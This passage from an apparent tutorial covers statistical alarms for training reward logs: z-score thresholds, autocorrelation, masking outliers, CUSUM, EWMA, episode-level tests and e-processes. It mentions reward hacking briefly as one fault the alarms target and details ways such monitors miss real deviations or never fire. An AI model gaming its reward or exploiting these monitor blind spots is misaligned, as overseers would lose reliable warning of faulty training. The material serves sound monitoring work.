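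The best threshold changes if the inputs change a lot. If an undetected fault wasted only $50 per check, a threshold of 3 would be cheapest, and if it wasted $2,000, a threshold of 2 would be. The best threshold also depends on the expected size of the fault. For a shift of three standard deviations, thresholds of 2.5 and 3 both catch the fault within about two checks, so 3 is clearly better because it causes fewer needless stops.

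Even the threshold in the table that best balances false alarms against missed faults produces about six false alarms for every real fault. This is acceptable here because a needless stop does relatively little harm, but any single alarm is probably false. The proportion of false alarms rises as faults become rarer, which a later section considers for reward hacking.

In some systems a false alarm does little harm. *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025) used z-scores to monitor the gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch of data pushes the model to change, while training a language model with about a billion parameters. When the norm was unusually high, the software shrank that one update and training continued. Of the thresholds tested, which ranged from 1.5 to 4, those of 3 or lower prevented every sudden jump in the model's error, while 3.5 and 4 each let one through.

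Kumar and colleagues chose a threshold of 2.5 as the best compromise, but the evidence for that exact number is weak. The final training error was almost the same for every threshold, and the best score on one of the two benchmarks came at 4. The result also doesn't directly apply to an alarm that stops a run, because a needless stop does far more harm than one shrunken update.

Engineers can also use two thresholds with different responses. The hospital study labels poor results an "alert" at the 5% level and an "alarm" at the 0.02% level, which correspond to z-scores of about 1.96 and 3.72. For the robot, crossing the lower threshold could trigger saving a copy of the model and a sample of recent episodes for someone to look at later, and only crossing the higher one would stop training.

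## Why do real reward logs break the promised false-alarm rate?

The rates in the last section, such as one false alarm in 370 checks for a threshold of 3, hold only when the values are independent and normally distributed and the baseline is exactly right. Reward logs seldom meet these conditions. This usually causes far too many false alarms, but some violations cause missed deviations instead, and a few prevent the alarm from ever firing.

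### Neighbouring rewards are alike

When the delivery robot turns into a crowded street, it earns few safety points on that step and probably on the next fifty. Statisticians call this similarity between nearby values autocorrelation. A common measure is ρ (rho), the correlation between each reward and the next, which is 0 for independent rewards and close to 1 when each reward nearly repeats the one before.

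A window of correlated rewards contains less information than the same number of independent rewards. Its effective sample size is the number of independent values that would estimate the mean equally well. According to *Effective sample size*, a manual page for the statistics program Stan, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of this number, not of the raw count.

If the correlation fades by the same factor at every step (0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73), the formula for a long series is:

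effective sample size = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

With 200 steps and ρ = 0.9, the effective sample size is 200 × 0.1 / 1.9, or about 10.5. An engineer who ignores the correlation will estimate the standard deviation of the window average by dividing the single-step standard deviation by √200 instead of √10.5, which makes the estimate too small by a factor of about 4.4. A deviation that the engineer calculates as 3 standard deviations is actually about 0.69, and the average of a healthy window deviates at least that much about half the time.

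| ρ | Effective sample size of 200 steps | False alarms with a threshold of 2.5 | False alarms with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.2% | 0.27% |
| 0.3 | 108 | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 67 | 15% | 8.3% |
| 0.7 | 35 | 29% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 57% | 49% |

Even a mild correlation of ρ = 0.3 makes false alarms ten times as common at a threshold of 3. Correlation also raises the false-alarm rate of tolerance rules. In the earlier example where every step earned one point, a tolerance of 5 percentage points gave a false alarm in about 12% of 200-step windows. With ρ = 0.9, the standard deviation of the share rises from 3.2 to 14 percentage points, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 72%.

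All these figures apply when engineers calculate the standard deviation from single steps. If they instead calculate it from the averages of many separate healthy windows, the result already includes the effect of correlation within each window.

Climate scientists have the same difficulty, because warm days tend to follow warm days. In *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, Zwiers and von Storch (1993) tried the formula on simulated series whose mean had not changed. They estimated the effective sample size from the same data as the mean, as one must with a real log. A test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of about 10% when the effective sample size was near 15, and came close to 5% only above about 30. At ρ = 0.9, an effective sample size of 30 requires 570 steps. If the effective sample size is hard to estimate, they recommend a deliberately low guess,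 which makes the test stricter than necessary.

They also describe a cruder remedy, keeping only observations far enough apart to be nearly independent, such as every fifth day. At ρ = 0.9, the robot's engineers would have to keep only one step in 29 to get the correlation below 0.05, which leaves about seven values in a 200-step window.

Trends are at least as easy to see by mistake. In a toolkit on serial correlation, Kirchner estimates that when ρ is about 0.5, a 5% test for a linear trend has a false-positive rate of roughly 30%. RewardGuard's "drift velocity" is the slope of a line fitted to scores from 30 overlapping windows of 200 steps each, and even the first and last windows share 171 steps. The scores will therefore rise and fall smoothly even on a healthy log, so a negative slope alone is very weak evidence that anything is getting worse.

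How strong is the correlation in real reward logs? Greenberg and Mannor measured it in HalfCheetah, a simulated task in which a two-dimensional cheetah has to run as fast as possible. They recorded 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each from an agent that had finished training, and found correlations that lasted for hundreds of steps. If ρ were 0.99, for example, the correlation would still be 37% after 100 steps, and a 200-step window would have an effective sample size of less than two. (The short formula gives 1.0 here, but it is inaccurate when the correlation lasts about as long as the window. The full version gives 1.8.)

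The formula is too simple for HalfCheetah, because the correlation between rewards at two steps depended on where the steps fell in the episode as well as how far apart they were. The variance also changed during the episode. In Pendulum, where the agent has to keep a pendulum upright, the variance at some steps was up to 100,000 times that at others.

Uneven variance causes false alarms even when the rewards are independent. If half the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and half have a standard deviation of 3, the overall standard deviation is about 2.24. A threshold of 3 standard deviations puts the limits 6.7 points from the mean. Rewards on the noisy steps cross these limits 2.5% of the time, so the overall false-alarm rate is about 1.3%, nearly five times the nominal rate. On a quiet step, a reward has to be 6.7 of that step's standard deviations from the mean to raise an alarm.

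Comparing whole episodes avoids much of this problem, because each episode starts afresh and has the same quiet and noisy stretches. Greenberg and Mannor note that this is common practice in reinforcement learning, but they developed their own tests partly to avoid waiting for an episode to end. Their agent also had a fixed policy, whereas during training the rewards of successive episodes can drift together because the agent is learning. A later section covers this drift.

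### A warm-up of one and a half windows

RewardGuard's 300-step warm-up contains 101 overlapping 200-step windows, one ending at each step from 200 to 300, but it has room for only one and a half that don't overlap.

Suppose the software calculates the baseline's standard deviation from those 101 windows, and that single steps are independent. Two windows picked at random are 34 steps apart on average, so they share 166 of their 200 steps and have a correlation of 0.83. The variance among the windows is therefore 1 − 0.83, or 17%, of the variance among windows that don't overlap. The calculated standard deviation is √0.17, or about 0.41, times the correct value.

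A threshold of 2.5 is therefore effectively a threshold of about 1.03. The baseline mean is also unreliable because it comes from so little data. Its variance is about 83% of a single window's, so the difference between a later window and the baseline mean has a standard deviation of √1.83, or 1.35. Since 1.03 / 1.35 is 0.76, the alarm fires on roughly 45% of later separate windows of a healthy log, instead of the promised 1.2%. The average rate over many runs would be slightly higher, because the estimated standard deviation varies a lot between warm-ups.

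Adding more separate windows to the baseline lowers the false-alarm rate fairly quickly. If the windows are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 2.5 gives about 8.5% false alarms with a baseline of 5 windows, 4.1% with 10 and 2.5% with 20. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a booklet for quality engineers by Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), mentions that control-chart limits are typically based on at least 20 groups of measurements. With 200-step windows, a baseline of 20 would require a warm-up of 4,000 steps, less than 1% of RewardGuard's example run.

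In HalfCheetah, a 300-step warm-up would end before the first episode does. The monitor would set its baseline from the first third of an episode and then compare the other two thirds against it.

But RewardGuard may not calculate the baseline from full windows. Its package page says only that the monitor "learns the normal ratio" during the warm-up, and other reasonable ways to calculate it cause missed deviations instead of false alarms.

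The software may learn the spread from single steps. If steps are independent, the share's standard deviation is √200, or about 14, times as large for a single step as for a 200-step window. To reach a z-score of 2.5, the window's share would then have to move by about 35 of its own standard deviations. If each step gives one point to either the task or safety, the task share of a single step is always 0% or 100%. With a 70/30 mix, its standard deviation is 46 percentage points, so the alarm would require a change of 115 points, which is impossible.

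RewardGuard also starts calculating shares at the first step, before the window is full. The early shares vary widely because they come from only a few rewards. If the baseline includes them all, its variance is about three times too large on average, so a threshold of 2.5 behaves like one of about 4.3. Even with a correct baseline mean, a shift of one standard deviation would then take more than 2,000 separate windows to catch instead of 15, and RewardGuard's whole example run has only about 2,500.

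A user could find out which error the software makes by feeding it an artificial log with a known, constant mix, counting the alarms, and then changing the mix.

### Rare rewards and heavy tails

Many reward components are yes-or-no, and some are triggered very rarely. Suppose the robot gets a one-point bonus for an event that happens on one step in a thousand. A 200-step window then contains 0.2 bonuses on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. A window with one bonus has a z-score of 1.8, and a window with two has a z-score of 4.0. About 1.7% of healthy windows contain two or more bonuses, so a threshold of 3 produces more than six times the promised number of false alarms.

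The same alarm can't detect the bonus disappearing, because a window with no bonuses has a z-score of −0.45, the lowest possible. The engineers could use a much longer window. With 10,000 steps they would expect 10 bonuses, and a window with none would have a z-score of about −3.2.

Other rewards have heavy tails, so extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard model for such data. The table compares it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation.

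| Threshold | False alarms, normal rewards | False alarms, heavy-tailed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.4% |
| 3.5 | 0.05% | 0.9% |

The heavy tails barely change the number of false alarms at a threshold of 2, but at 3 they cause five times as many as normally distributed rewards would. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3 removes only about 40% of the false alarms from this log, compared with more than three quarters if the rewards were normally distributed.

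Averaging helps because averages of many independent rewards are closer to a normal distribution than single rewards. But if most of a component's points come from rare, large rewards, even a long window may contain too few of them for its average to be close to normal. Zwiers and von Storch similarly warn that daily rainfall, which is also far from normally distributed, can seriously compromise their tests.

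### Outliers that hide themselves

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, call it masking when outliers distort the baseline and so escape detection. Their example is five measurements of a length, 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, in which someone has recorded 6.31 as 63.1. The mistake raises the mean from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41, so the wrong value has a z-score of only 1.79, below a threshold of 2.5.

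No mistake could have scored higher. Take a window of n values, of which all but one are 0 and the last is d. The mean is d/n and the standard deviation is d/√n, so the z-score of the odd value is:

(d − d/n) / (d/√n) = (n − 1) / √n

The d cancels out, so the size of the outlier doesn't matter. The result is the ceiling given earlier for a value judged against its own window, which is 1.79 for n = 5 and 2.85 for n = 10. A value in either window can therefore never reach a threshold of 3. Samuelson (1968), in *How Deviant Can You Be?*, proved a limit of this kind for any finite group. His example was that nobody could be a million standard deviations above the mean for men, because there were fewer than 4 billion men.

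Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, found the ceiling in real monitoring data. They studied more than 600,000 disk drives in groups of 14, using z-scores to find drives that were much busier than the rest of their group. The z-scores stopped abruptly at 3.474, which is 13/√14, the ceiling for a group of 14. The team that had supplied the data attributed the cutoff to physical constraints.

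Several outliers lower the ceiling further. Chamness and Traylor show that when k of the n values are equally extreme, the largest possible z-score is:

√((n − 1)(n − k) / (nk))

Their paper mistakenly says that 55 values are enough for five such outliers to reach a z-score of 4. By the formula, they reach only 3.1 with 55 values and need 86 values to reach 4.

If a metric jumps to a new level and stays there, each check adds another equally extreme value to the window, which lowers the highest z-score the new level can reach. With a window of 30, that maximum is 5.3 after the first new value, 3.7 after the second and 2.95 after the third. If its window includes the latest value, a z-score alert with the Weights & Biases defaults of 30 values and a threshold of 3 can therefore catch a clean jump only on the first two checks.

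Leaving the latest value out of the mean and standard deviation removes the ceiling, but it doesn't help with outliers already in the baseline. The robot's baseline had 20 windows with a mean task share of 72% and a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose a jackpot had pushed one of those windows up to 92%, while the other 19 kept the same mean and standard deviation. The baseline mean would be 73% and its standard deviation 4.9 points. A later rise to 80% would then have a z-score of 1.4 instead of 4.

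### When the median helps

The usual remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normal. One outlier barely affects either the median or the MAD, and the median stays reasonable until nearly half the data are bad. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's example, the wrongly recorded length gets a robust score of 1,277.5.

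Iglewicz and Hoaglin compare ordinary and modified z-scores on ten numbers, eight between 2.1 and 2.6 and two outliers of 8.2 and 8.3. The outliers inflate the mean and standard deviation, so their ordinary z-scores are only 1.87 and 1.91. Their modified z-scores, which use the median and the MAD, are about 26. They suggest flagging scores above 3.5 as possible outliers. In simulated samples of ten normal values, however, a threshold of 3.41 still produced a false outlier in about one sample in ten, so small baselines remain a problem.

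*Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, a 2017 paper on monitoring computer systems, favors the median and MAD because a single anomaly can distort the mean. It also notes that the MAD multiplier of 1.4826 is specific to normal data and that other distributions need their own. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which looked for faulty battery cycles, found that the 1.4826 multiplier gave more false positives than one calculated from a percentile of the data's standardized distribution.

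Robust scores also have drawbacks when nothing is wrong with the baseline. On normally distributed data, the median needs about 57% more values than the mean to be equally precise. On yes-or-no rewards, the MAD can fail completely. If more than half the values are the same, as with the robot's rare bonus, the MAD is zero and a single bonus gets an infinite score. Cloudflare had this problem with websites that had received no suspicious requests. It is more common with the MAD than with the standard deviation, which is zero only when all the values are identical.

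Heavy tails also raise the false-alarm rate. A modified z-score with a threshold of 3.5 flags 0.05% of normally distributed values, but about 2.9% of healthy values for the heavy-tailed rewards in the table above. An ordinary z-score flags 0.9% of those rewards. Extreme values are a routine part of such a log, but the MAD ignores them, so they don't widen the limits. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) uses a MAD rule to find mislabelled crops and limits the flags to 10% of any group, so that a few heavy-tailed groups can't dominate the flags. This cap is reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but it doesn't give a training alarm a known false-alarm rate.

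The choice therefore depends on where the extreme values come from. If a logging error or a brief fault put them in the baseline, the median and MAD are better. If the robot occasionally wins a jackpot, the limits should allow for jackpots, and engineers need enough healthy episodes to see how often they happen. Neither choice corrects for a short warm-up, because the MAD of 101 overlapping windows is too small for the same reason their standard deviation is.

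## Which tests find small changes and still control false alarms?

A z-score rule with a threshold of 3 takes 44 checks on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation. Each check uses only the current value, so ten mildly high values in a row raise no alarm. Tests that accumulate evidence across checks can catch the same shift in about 10 checks, with slightly fewer false alarms.

### CUSUM and EWMA

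The best known of these tests is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. The software keeps a running total, C. At every check, it takes the new z-score, subtracts a small allowance k and adds the result to the total, which can't fall below zero:

new C = max(0, old C + z − k)

On a healthy log, the z-scores average zero, so the allowance k keeps pulling the total C back down. If the mean rises by more than k standard deviations, C climbs, and the alarm fires when it exceeds a limit h. A second total, calculated with −z instead of z, detects falls in the mean.

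Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. In the table below, the delivery robot's task share has a baseline mean of 72% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The true share rises from window 3 onwards.

| Window | Task share | z-score | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | +0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | +1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 74% | +1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 76% | +2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 73% | +0.5 | 3.0 |
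| 7 | 75% | +1.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 76% | +2.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

The alarm fires in window 8, although no window has a z-score above 2. The total also gives an estimate of the new task share. It has been above zero for six windows, so the average z-score over those windows is 5.5 / 6 + 0.5, or 1.42, which corresponds to a task share of 74.8%.

This estimate is too low if the total was already above zero when the change began. In a simulated example from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the mean jumps from 50 to 56.6 at the eighth value, and CUSUM raises the alarm at the twelfth. Ordinary fluctuations had kept the total above zero since the second value, so the estimate includes six values from before the change and is only 55.2.

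The chapter also gives the average number of checks until an alarm, for independent and normally distributed values:

| Shift, in standard deviations | z-score rule, threshold 3 | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

SigmaXL, a statistics program, lowers CUSUM's limit so that CUSUM and the z-score rule give false alarms equally often. CUSUM then detects a one-standard-deviation shift in an average of 9.93 checks. The z-score rule is still slightly faster for very large shifts, so engineers often run both.

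The last column shows the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). Each new average is λ times the latest value plus (1 − λ) times the previous average, so older values count for less and less. With λ = 0.2, as in the table, its delays are almost the same as CUSUM's. With λ = 0.4, it reacts faster to large shifts and a little more slowly to small ones.

CUSUM works best if engineers know what size of shift they are looking for. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommend setting k to half that size, which gives the shortest delay for that shift at any given rate of false alarms. A variant called the head start is useful in training because it can detect a failed fix sooner. It sets both totals to h/2 instead of zero after a restart. If an attempted fix didn't work, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 checks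 to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm on a healthy log falls only from 465 checks to 430.

The main disadvantage of adding up small deviations is that errors in the baseline add up too. If the baseline mean is half a standard deviation too low, a healthy log looks as if it has shifted up by that much. CUSUM then raises a false alarm every 38 checks on average instead of every 465. With the same error, the z-score rule raises one every 155 checks on average. The baseline mean is off by at least half a standard deviation about a quarter of the time when it is estimated from five independent windows, and about one time in 40 when it is estimated from 20.

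The spread is uncertain too. One remedy is to resample the baseline data many times and widen the limits until at least 90% of the resampled baselines give the intended run length. In the textbook's example, a baseline of 100 values requires EWMA limits about 15% wider. Correlation between successive values also causes extra false alarms, because a chance run of high values adds up just as a real shift does.

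### Treating an episode as one observation

CUSUM assumes independent values from one distribution, but the rewards within an episode are usually neither independent nor identically distributed. Greenberg and Mannor built a test that uses these differences and dependencies between steps. It assumes only that episodes are independent of one another and follow the same distribution, so it treats an episode of T steps as a single observation with T entries. From a reference set of recorded episodes, the test estimates the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the reward at each step varies and how much the rewards at each pair of steps vary together.

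Suppose something in the environment changes and lowers the expected reward by the same amount at every step. Greenberg and Mannor prove that if the rewards are jointly normal, the most powerful test at any given false-alarm rate uses the weighted sum

s = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹X

where X is the list of rewards, Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and 1ᵀ is a row of ones. The alarm fires when s is too low. If the steps are independent, the formula simply divides each reward by the variance of its step, so noisy steps count for less.

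Suppose an episode has two steps whose rewards, X₁ and X₂, are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and both expected rewards fall by 1. The expected plain sum, X₁ + X₂, falls by 2, but its standard deviation is √(1 + 9), or 3.16, so the fall is 0.63 standard deviations. The expected weighted sum, X₁ + X₂/9, falls by 1.11 and its standard deviation is 1.05, so the fall is 1.05 standard deviations. A test on the plain sum would need about 2.8 times as many episodes to have the same power.

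Correlation can make the difference larger. If the two steps had a correlation of 0.8, the noisy step would get a negative weight, because it would mainly be useful for estimating the noise it shares with the first step. The fall would then be 1.27 standard deviations in the weighted sum and 0.52 in the plain one.

A second theorem shows that with enough episodes, the weighted test is at least as powerful as the plain mean even when rewards aren't normally distributed, and its advantage grows as the noise becomes more uneven. If each episode has only one reward, as when a language model gets one score per answer, the two tests are identical.

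Real changes often affect only part of an episode, so Greenberg and Mannor also derived a test for partial degradation. It assumes that the expected reward falls at an unknown fraction p of the steps and stays the same at the others. The test subtracts the expected rewards from the observed ones, multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹ and adds up only the lowest p × T entries. The experiments used p = 0.9.

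### One threshold for a whole sequence of tests

Both tests still need a threshold that allows for repeated checking. Greenberg and Mannor set it with a procedure called BFAR (bootstrap for false alarm rate control), which works as follows:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set, allowing repeats, and join them into an artificial healthy log.
2. Run every planned test on that log at every planned check and record the smallest p-value.
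3. Repeat this many times.
4. Set the threshold so that the smallest p-value falls below it in 5% of the artificial logs.

BFAR never breaks up an episode, so the artificial logs keep all the correlations and uneven noise within it. They also reproduce the overlap between tests, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. In HalfCheetah, for example, Greenberg and Mannor checked 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, using two lookback windows each time, which makes 4,000 tests of each kind. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00125% from each test, even though most of the tests share nearly all their data.

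The method was tested on agents trained for three simulated tasks: Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. In Humanoid, a simulated person has to walk without falling.

| Task | Steps per episode | Reference episodes | Episodes per monitored block | Lookback windows | Checks per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | 3,000 | 30 | 3 and 30 episodes | 20 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5 and 50 episodes | 40 |
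| Humanoid | 200 | 5,000 | 30 | 3 and 30 episodes | 10 |

For each task, they changed the environment in several ways, such as strengthening gravity or increasing the penalty for the effort of moving (the control cost). Every scenario had 100 blocks of episodes, and in one scenario they left the environment unchanged to measure false alarms. They compared their tests with the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which checks for a change in any direction in a list of averages. BFAR set the threshold for every test to target one false alarm in 20 blocks.

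All the tests had false-alarm rates close to 5%, although the rewards were far from independent or normal. The new tests detected every increase in control cost, usually within a few episodes, while the three standard tests detected few of them. In Pendulum, the plain mean did not detect even a tripling of the control cost.

Standard tests sometimes did worse with more data. In HalfCheetah the later part of an episode is noisier, so in some scenarios the mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test were more powerful after the first 100 steps than after one full episode, or even ten. Using two lookback windows also helped, because the short one quickly caught a 30% rise in control cost, but only the long one had enough data to catch a 10% rise.

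The weighted test can fail badly when some rewards fall and others rise. Lengthening the pole in Pendulum lowered many rewards but slightly raised a few with very large weights, so the weighted sum did not reveal the deterioration. The partial-degradation test worked despite a similar problem in HalfCheetah, but not with Pendulum's extreme weights. Greenberg and Mannor therefore ran the plain mean, Hotelling's test and the partial-degradation test together, using BFAR to set a joint threshold. This combination was never much worse than the best of its three parts.

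With a shorter pole, the test raised an alarm because a few heavily weighted rewards fell, even though the average reward went up. Greenberg and Mannor count this as an early warning, but an engineer who cares only about total reward would call it a false alarm.

The method needs a fair amount of healthy data to estimate its covariance matrix, which has about 500,000 distinct entries for an episode of 1,000 steps. For HalfCheetah, the researchers condensed each episode into 40 values, which leaves 820 entries to estimate, and they report reasonable results with as few as 300 reference episodes.

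A more serious limit for training logs is that the test requires a fixed agent. In these experiments, the same policy produced the reference and monitored episodes, so any real difference had to come from the environment. During training, every update changes the policy, which changes the mean rewards and their covariance, so the test would eventually flag ordinary learning. The detection rates above therefore don't apply to a training run. Resampling whole training runs instead of episodes could help, as the next section explains.

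### Changes that leave the mean alone

The robot's rewards could become more erratic without changing on average. CUSUM can detect this if engineers first convert each z-score into a measure of its size:

v = (√|z| − 0.822) / 0.349

On a healthy, normally distributed log, v has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation of the rewards rises by 50%, a CUSUM of v takes about 19 checks to detect it, compared with 103 for a test of single values of v with the same false alarm rate. A shift in the mean also raises v, so engineers should watch the ordinary CUSUM as well.

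Tests of the whole distribution can detect a change of any kind. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the cumulative distribution, which gives the fraction of values at or below each possible reward. Its statistic D is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

D is 0 if the two match perfectly and 1 if every value in one sample is higher than every value in the other.

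Suppose the robot's rewards change from the bell curve in the first section to the two clusters described there, at 8 and 12 points, which have the same mean and standard deviation. In the healthy distribution, 84% of episodes score below 12 points, compared with only 50% in the new one, so D is about 0.34. With a large reference sample, a KS test at the 5% level would detect this change from about 15 independent episodes, and a test at the 0.27% level from about 30.

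The test has to use individual rewards, because the average of a long window looks much the same in both cases. It also assumes that the rewards are independent, and a recent experiment shows what can happen when they aren't.

In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two agents together for 40,000 short episodes. One agent saw the colour of a goal and sent a message, and the other had to move to the landmark of that colour. Halfway through, the researchers either changed the landmarks' colours or started rewarding a different landmark. After every episode, a KS test compared the latest 10 values with a sample of the 15 before them. The researchers tried three kinds of input to the test, with three training runs for each kind of change.

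| Input to the KS test | Average alarms before the change | Average episodes to the first alarm after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward of each episode | 0 to 0.3 | 4,178 and 18,424 (only two of six runs raised one) |
| Average over the last 8 episodes | about 300 | 52 to 104 |
| How fast that average is changing | 8 to 11 | 251 to 262 |

The first version hardly ever fires because its settings require D to exceed 0.92, so all 10 recent rewards must be above nearly all the earlier ones or below nearly all of them. If the reference sample also has 10 values and the rewards are independent, about 0.2 alarms should occur by chance in 20,000 episodes, which fits the results.

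Averaging raised the number of alarms to about 300. A likely reason is that each 8-episode average shares seven episodes with the next, so neighboring averages rise and fall together, and a group of them often lies entirely above or below the group just before it. Some alarms may also reflect ordinary learning, because the agents were still in training.

This version probably appears fastest only because it raises alarms so often. With 300 alarms in 20,000 episodes, it raises one every 67 episodes on average, whether or not anything has changed. A first alarm 52 to 104 episodes after the change is therefore about what chance would produce.

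The third version, which Saberi Khomami and Vassileva recommend, does better. It squares the change in the 8-episode average from one episode to the next, then smooths the result before applying the KS test. At its false-alarm rate, a chance alarm would take about 2,000 episodes to occur, so an average delay of about 250 episodes is reasonable evidence that it detected the change.

But that evidence comes from only six runs, and the method is sensitive to its settings. In the colour-change runs, averaging over 5 episodes instead of 8 increased the delay to 674 episodes, and averaging over 10 increased it to 1,100. Without the final smoothing, the method detected none of the three changes. The researchers chose their settings partly from these same runs, so the method could well perform worse on new ones.

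### Guarantees that hold however often one checks

Greenberg and Mannor's threshold is valid only for the planned number of checks. Another family of tests stays valid however often engineers check the log and whenever they stop. These tests work like a series of bets that the log is unhealthy.

Suppose a reward component appears in at most 10% of a language model's answers when training is healthy, and engineers want to detect a rise to 40%. They start with an imaginary dollar and multiply it by 4 for each answer that has the component and by 2/3 for each answer that doesn't. At the healthy rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet makes no money on average. The probability of reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how long they keep betting.

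Statisticians call the value of such a bet an e-process. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes one as an alarm for drift in a reward model, which scores another model's outputs. The software sets the size of each bet from past data only, and the alarm fires when the e-process reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

A single bet is slow to detect a late change, because it may have lost most of its money by then. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by placing a new one-dollar bet at every check and adding up the value of all of them:

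new total = multiplier × (old total + 1)

If the component appears in answers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, the totals after each of the seven answers are $4, $20, $14, $60, $244, $163 and $657. With a limit of $370, the alarm fires at the seventh answer.

Shin and colleagues prove that, with a limit of $370, a false alarm on a healthy log takes at least 370 checks on average. The main idea is that bets on a healthy log don't grow on average. Each check adds a $1 bet, so the expected total is never more than the number of dollars staked. Since the total is at least $370 when the alarm fires, the alarm must take at least 370 checks on average.

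The proof doesn't require rewards to be normal, identically distributed or independent, but correlation can still invalidate a badly designed bet. In the example, the probability of the component appearing must be at most 10% at every check, whatever happened before. If appearances cluster, so that the probability is 50% just after one, the average multiplier then is 2.33 and the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can avoid this by betting once per independent episode, or by using a higher healthy rate that covers the clusters.

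Shin and colleagues tested their method on basketball scores, which have no obvious statistical model. They looked for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers' average points difference from −1 or lower to above +1, assuming only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons, the alarm fired during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

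Such broad guarantees make detection somewhat slower. If both the healthy and the changed distribution are known exactly, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for its run length. For a one-standard-deviation rise in normal rewards, CUSUM's total is the logarithm of the best bet, so its usual limit of h = 5 corresponds to e⁵, or $148. The general theorem therefore guarantees a run length of only 148 checks in that direction, but the actual run length for independent normal rewards is about 930. To guarantee 930 without assuming exact normality, engineers would have to raise h to 6.8, and would then need about 14 checks to catch the shift instead of 10.

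Even a test with a long average run length can occasionally raise a false alarm early. To limit the chance of any false alarm in the whole run, engineers can divide one dollar among all the bets. With 100 planned checks and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the Bonferroni correction from the earlier section would take about 150 checks on average to catch a one-standard-deviation shift. Dividing the dollar equally among 200 bets, one in each direction at each check, reduces the average to about 17. If the run has no planned end, later bets must start with less and less money. Shin and colleagues note that the delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change occurs.

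Confidence sequences give the same kind of protection to an estimate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true mean at one check chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true mean. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give this formula for independent rewards with standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's:

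average ± 1.7σ × √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t)

Here t is the number of rewards so far and α is the acceptable probability of error, such as 0.05. A simpler method divides α among the checks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives check n a share proportional to 1/n², so the shares never total more than α, however many checks are run.

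After 200 yes-or-no rewards with an average near 50%, the ordinary interval is about ±7 percentage points. The formula from Howard and colleagues gives ±14 points and the simpler method ±19. Their more complicated version stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes. With an interval twice as wide, engineers need about four times as much data for the same precision.

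A confidence sequence for the average since the start is also slow to detect late changes. Suppose the robot earns 10 points per episode for 1,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of 2, and then drops to 9. The old episodes dilute the drop, so ruling out a mean of 10 with Howard and colleagues' formula would take about 300 more episodes, compared with 38 for CUSUM. Confidence sequences are more useful for measuring something that isn't supposed to change. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses them to estimate the average score of a fixed robot policy, so testers can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

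## What should a log be compared with while the agent is still learning?

Most of the tests in the last section look for a departure from a steady healthy state, but a learning agent doesn't have one. Training should change the rewards, so the null hypothesis of no change is false in every healthy run. Engineers therefore need a baseline that allows for learning. They can use recent values, early values from the same run, a formula for the learning curve, or other runs of the same recipe. (The next section covers declared targets.)

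### Rolling baselines absorb slow change

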